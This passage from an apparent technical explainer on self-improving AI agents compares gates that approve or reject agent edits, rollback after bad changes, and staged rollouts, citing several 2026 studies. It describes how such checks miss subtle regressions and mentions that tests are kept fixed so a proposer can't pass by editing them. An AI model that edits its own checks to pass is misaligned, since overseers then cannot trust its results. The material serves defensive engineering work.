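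PACE showed this loss with the milder planted fault, where it gained 14 points and the greedy rule gained 18. ZayxShawn accepts that PACE is the wrong tool when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one does more harm than a false commit. The variant that corrected for error across rounds did much worse, and at a 1% error level it gained nothing in an experiment where a 57-point improvement was available.

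A gate can also miss a real improvement because of how it scores candidates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE records only wins and losses, so it can miss a small but consistent gain. If a candidate makes every explanation slightly clearer but changes no outcome from wrong to right, SAGE scores every comparison as a tie.

Cai and colleagues found an improvement that their gate probably missed. In their test on data-science problems, the gate estimated that one proposal would add 14.6 points from failed tasks, well above the required 5. But with 48 validation tasks, the lower end of the margin of error was 3.8, so the gate rejected the proposal. When the researchers later ran the agent with and without the change on 56 other tasks, the results supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points. They rechecked only three promising candidates, so this case doesn't show how often such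 losses occur.

A gate can lose fewer good changes if it sends a flawed candidate back for repair. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small set of tests to each of an agent's skills, built from the skill's past successes and failures. Some tests check the answer, some check that the agent took a necessary step, and some forbid a known mistake. If a candidate fails too many critical tests, the gate rejects it immediately. Otherwise, the proposer receives the failures and gets a limited number of attempts to fix them. The tests stay the same between attempts, so the proposer can't pass by changing them.

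Across four evolution methods and three benchmarks, this gate raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered accuracy on new ones by 0.8 to 1.5 points. It added about 14% to the cost. That is worthwhile for an agent whose users depend on its existing skills. The accompanying theorem offers less protection than these results suggest, because it limits the average loss on old tasks only to the share that the tests don't cover, which Yi and colleagues measured at 11% to 29%.

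### The ceiling under the Two-Gate rule

Some gates stop approving improvements once an agent becomes good enough. The Two-Gate rule treats the full allowance for damage to solved tasks as if the candidate had used it, and requires the gain on failed tasks to be larger. As the agent improves, fewer failures remain to supply that gain. Let J be the incumbent's true average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, Z its failure rate, A the allowance, and ε the combined error in the gate's estimates. Cai and colleagues show that the rule can approve a further improvement only if:

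J < 1 − (1 − Z) × A − ε

No gain can exceed 1 − J, the remaining room for improvement. Under the formula, this room must be larger than the assumed damage plus the error.

For a refund agent whose decisions are either right or wrong, J equals 1 − Z. With an allowance of 2 points and a combined error of 3 points, the gate stops approving anything once the agent is right about 95.1% of the time. Raising the allowance to 5 points lowers that ceiling to about 92.4%. A larger allowance lets riskier candidates pass the check on solved tasks, but the gate then requires a larger gain to offset the risk.

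Cai and colleagues' alternative, the Measured-margin rule, subtracts the damage a candidate appears to cause from its gain. It counts only drops on solved tasks as damage, adds a margin for error, and approves the candidate if the remaining gain is above zero and the measured damage is within a separate limit.

Suppose the incumbent is right 96% of the time, and a candidate fixes half of the incumbent's failures, which adds 2 points to the average. The candidate's success on tasks the incumbent already solved falls by 0.2 points. With an allowance of 2 points, the Two-Gate rule subtracts 0.96 × 2, or 1.92 points, from this gain, which leaves only 0.08 points to cover errors in the estimates. The Measured-margin rule subtracts 0.96 × 0.2, or about 0.2 points, and leaves 1.8.

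This removes the ceiling that the allowance creates, but the team still needs precise measurements. Each time the remaining room for improvement halves, the validation method that Cai and colleagues analyze needs roughly four times as many tasks and four times as many runs of each task, or about 16 times as many runs in all. They also prove that the minimum number of runs any reliable method needs in the worst case doubles with each halving, so safely improving an agent that is already very good takes many runs under any rule.

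### Whether an accepted change is permanent

These costs are easier to justify if nobody can undo a bad change. Wang and colleagues assume nobody can when they give regressions extra weight, and *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in support of that assumption. An agent wrote new skills over five rounds of 50 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, with three attempts at each task. In one version, every new skill went straight into the agent's prompt, while in the other, skills had to pass a gate first.

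| Round | Skills, no gate | Success, no gate | Skills, gated | Success, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Shang and colleagues then tried to repair the ungated agent. Deleting eight harmful skills recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points it had lost since round 3. Also deleting everything derived from those skills raised the recovery to 6.7 points. They call this damage skill contamination and describe it as structurally irreversible. The model reads old skills while writing new ones, so bad advice can remain in later skills after the original is deleted. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program Git led to two more, on merging and rebasing. Both remained after the researchers deleted the first.

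The experiment shows that deleting selected skills is a poor remedy, but the damage could still be reversed. Because the skills are text, a team that had saved the round 3 collection could restore all 105 skills and get back the agent that scored 62%. The team would lose the 74 skills added since then, but could retest them one at a time.

The measurements are also rough. The 95% intervals around the scores are about 30 points wide, and a recovery of 1.7 points is two or three attempts out of 150. The agent was tested on the same 50 tasks it had learned its skills from. On a separate benchmark of 200 shell-command tasks, the supposedly contaminated collection scored 65.5%, compared with 57.5% for three handwritten skills and 69.0% for the gated collection.

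Engineers who run agents in production tend to assume that they can restore earlier versions. The AWS guide *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends that teams keep every version of a prompt and be able to restore a good one within five minutes. It also recommends choosing that version in advance, because the most recent one may be only an hour old and unproven, and rehearsing the procedure every quarter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) credits the tests and rollback step in a system called Memento-Skills with making revisions reversible.

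Wu and colleagues take a position between these two. They agree that a team can often restore a saved version, but point out that it can't recover the resources it has spent or the opportunities it would have had on a different path.

### What restoring the old text leaves in place

Rollback stops a bad version from doing further harm but doesn't undo what it already did, so the time needed to notice a problem usually matters more than the time needed to restore a file. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. The company's engineers had added a limit on message length to the coding agent's system prompt. They released the change on April 16, after weeks of testing had shown no sign of a regression. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and they removed the limit on April 20.

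People wrote that line, but an evolution loop could easily generate the same one. Two other changes, which lasted 34 and 15 days, were also hurting the product in the same period. Because the three affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish them from ordinary variation in feedback. A loop that promotes a new version every few days could regularly cause this confusion, and a team can't roll back the right change until it knows which one is responsible.

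Later changes may also depend on the bad one. If the refund agent's twelfth edit was harmful and the shop discovers this after the twentieth, removing only the twelfth leaves eight edits that the proposer based on prompts containing the bad instruction. Restoring the eleventh version removes those eight as well, including any that helped. To be more selective, the shop needs a record of which prompt the proposer was given for each edit. Shang and colleagues note that existing skill libraries don't keep such a record.

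The bad version also leaves behind conversations that may enter the training set, the agent's memory or the replay set. If customers gave high ratings to false promises of a refund, the restored agent could learn from those ratings to make the same promises in its next round of evolution. Yi and colleagues store the skill version with every recorded attempt, which would let a team find and exclude the affected records.

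Conditions may also have changed since the old prompt was last used. If the shop has shortened its refund period, restoring that prompt will bring back the longer one. A team should therefore test the version it plans to restore on current cases before it needs to roll back.

### Keeping new changes on trial

Many designs combine a gate with some way to limit or reverse its mistakes. Shang and colleagues' gate sorts skills into cold, warm and hot tiers, and the agent reads only the hot ones. The system records each new skill as cold. To become warm, a skill must have the right format, do no harm when added to the agent on 14 held-out tasks, and pass a language model's check for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. The gate then builds the hot tier by adding one warm skill at a time, and keeps a skill only if the whole set performs better with it.

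The last step is meant to catch skills that work alone but may conflict with others. When the researchers removed it, the hot tier grew from 37 skills to 58 and success fell from 72% to 64%. Removing the replay on held-out tasks lowered success by 10 points, removing the model's check lowered it by 4, and removing the format check lowered it by 2. The tiers also keep rejected skills out of the model's input when it writes new ones, so their faults can't carry over.

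The gate set the agent back early, leaving it 2 points behind in round 2. It also requires running the agent on held-out tasks for many of the proposed skills, and 14 tasks are too few to rule out a small decline.

Much of the team behind the Two-Gate rule had earlier built a system that puts more weight on what happens after approval. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that rewrites the control code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant used through chat apps.

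1. MOSS collects a batch of conversations that went badly, either from a regular scan or because the user complained.
2. A coding agent diagnoses the failures and edits the code, with separate reviews of the plan and the result.
3. MOSS runs the new version on the batch several times, in isolation from the user's live assistant.
4. If the failures appear to be fixed, MOSS notifies the user and waits for approval.
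5. After approval, it installs the new version and checks its health every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. Three successful checks in a row confirm the change. Otherwise, MOSS restores the last version known to work.

In a test on four office tasks, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 in one cycle. The same four tasks had guided the edit, and the researchers approved the change automatically, so the result shows that the process can repair known failures but not that it protects other abilities.

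The last three steps guard against different problems, but none of them guards well against a subtle regression. The batch contains only failures, so it can't show whether the new version breaks something that worked. The user may not notice the regression either. The health checks test only whether the software is running and responding, so an assistant that promised every customer a refund would pass them. A rollback also keeps the user's stored conversations and memory. Users usually want this, but the old code may restart with bad data the faulty version wrote there.

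### What a small rollout can detect

A staged rollout extends the trial to real users. AWS advises sending a new version 5% to 10% of traffic at first and raising the share only if quality measures stay good. A companion page, *Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, recommends testing every change offline first and warns against agents that modify themselves while running, because one bad update could reach every user. AWS's *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs* also recommends alarms for prompts that passed their tests but get worse in use.

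This method needs many users who can be divided between versions. OpenClaw serves one person from one installation, with that person's memory and accounts attached, so MOSS cannot try a change on other users first.

Even with many users, a small rollout detects frequent failures much sooner than rare ones. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is:

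1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. The refund shop has 2,000 conversations a day, so a 1% rollout sends 20 of them a day to the new version.

| How often the failure occurs | Conversations needed | 1% rollout | 10% rollout | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days | 36 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months | 15 days | 36 hours |
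| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years | 5 months | 15 days |

These times assume that somebody recognizes the failure as soon as it happens. In that case, a smaller rollout only delays the first failure, and one customer suffers it either way. A smaller rollout helps when the team is slow to recognize the failure. If complaints take a week to reach the team, a failure in one conversation out of 20 would affect about 700 customers under a full release but only seven under a 1% rollout.

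An ordinary decline in quality takes longer to detect than a striking new failure, because the old version makes mistakes too. Suppose the old version resolves 80% of conversations and the new one resolves 77%. Each customer gets only one version, so the team can't pair the results. With the same 5% error and 80% power, it needs about 1,100 conversations with the new version, which takes eight weeks at 1% of traffic or six days at 10%. About 34 more customers get the wrong outcome than with the old version. If staff can correct the mistakes, a shop might reasonably accept this to avoid a long test before release, since it gets much the same evidence from customers as it would from test cases.

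Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, tested both approaches in a robot simulator by deliberately damaging some new versions of the robots' skills. A gate before release stopped all 12 damaged versions but also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged ones. A detector that watched for falling performance after release caught nine of 12, and all three misces came from the same training run. The results illustrate the trade-off between rejecting good versions before release and missing bad ones afterward, but the sample is small, the gate's settings made its perfect record almost certain, and the system retrains neural networks instead of editing text.

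Rare, severe failures are the hardest to leave to monitoring. If the refund agent reveals another customer's address once in 10,000 conversations, a two-week rollout at 1% has less than a 3% chance of showing it. But the failure may be rare only because the situation that triggers it is rare. For example, one conversation in 1,000 might include a request for somebody else's address, and the agent might give it out one time in ten. A test before release with 30 such requests would then catch the fault about 96% of the time, without exposing a real customer.
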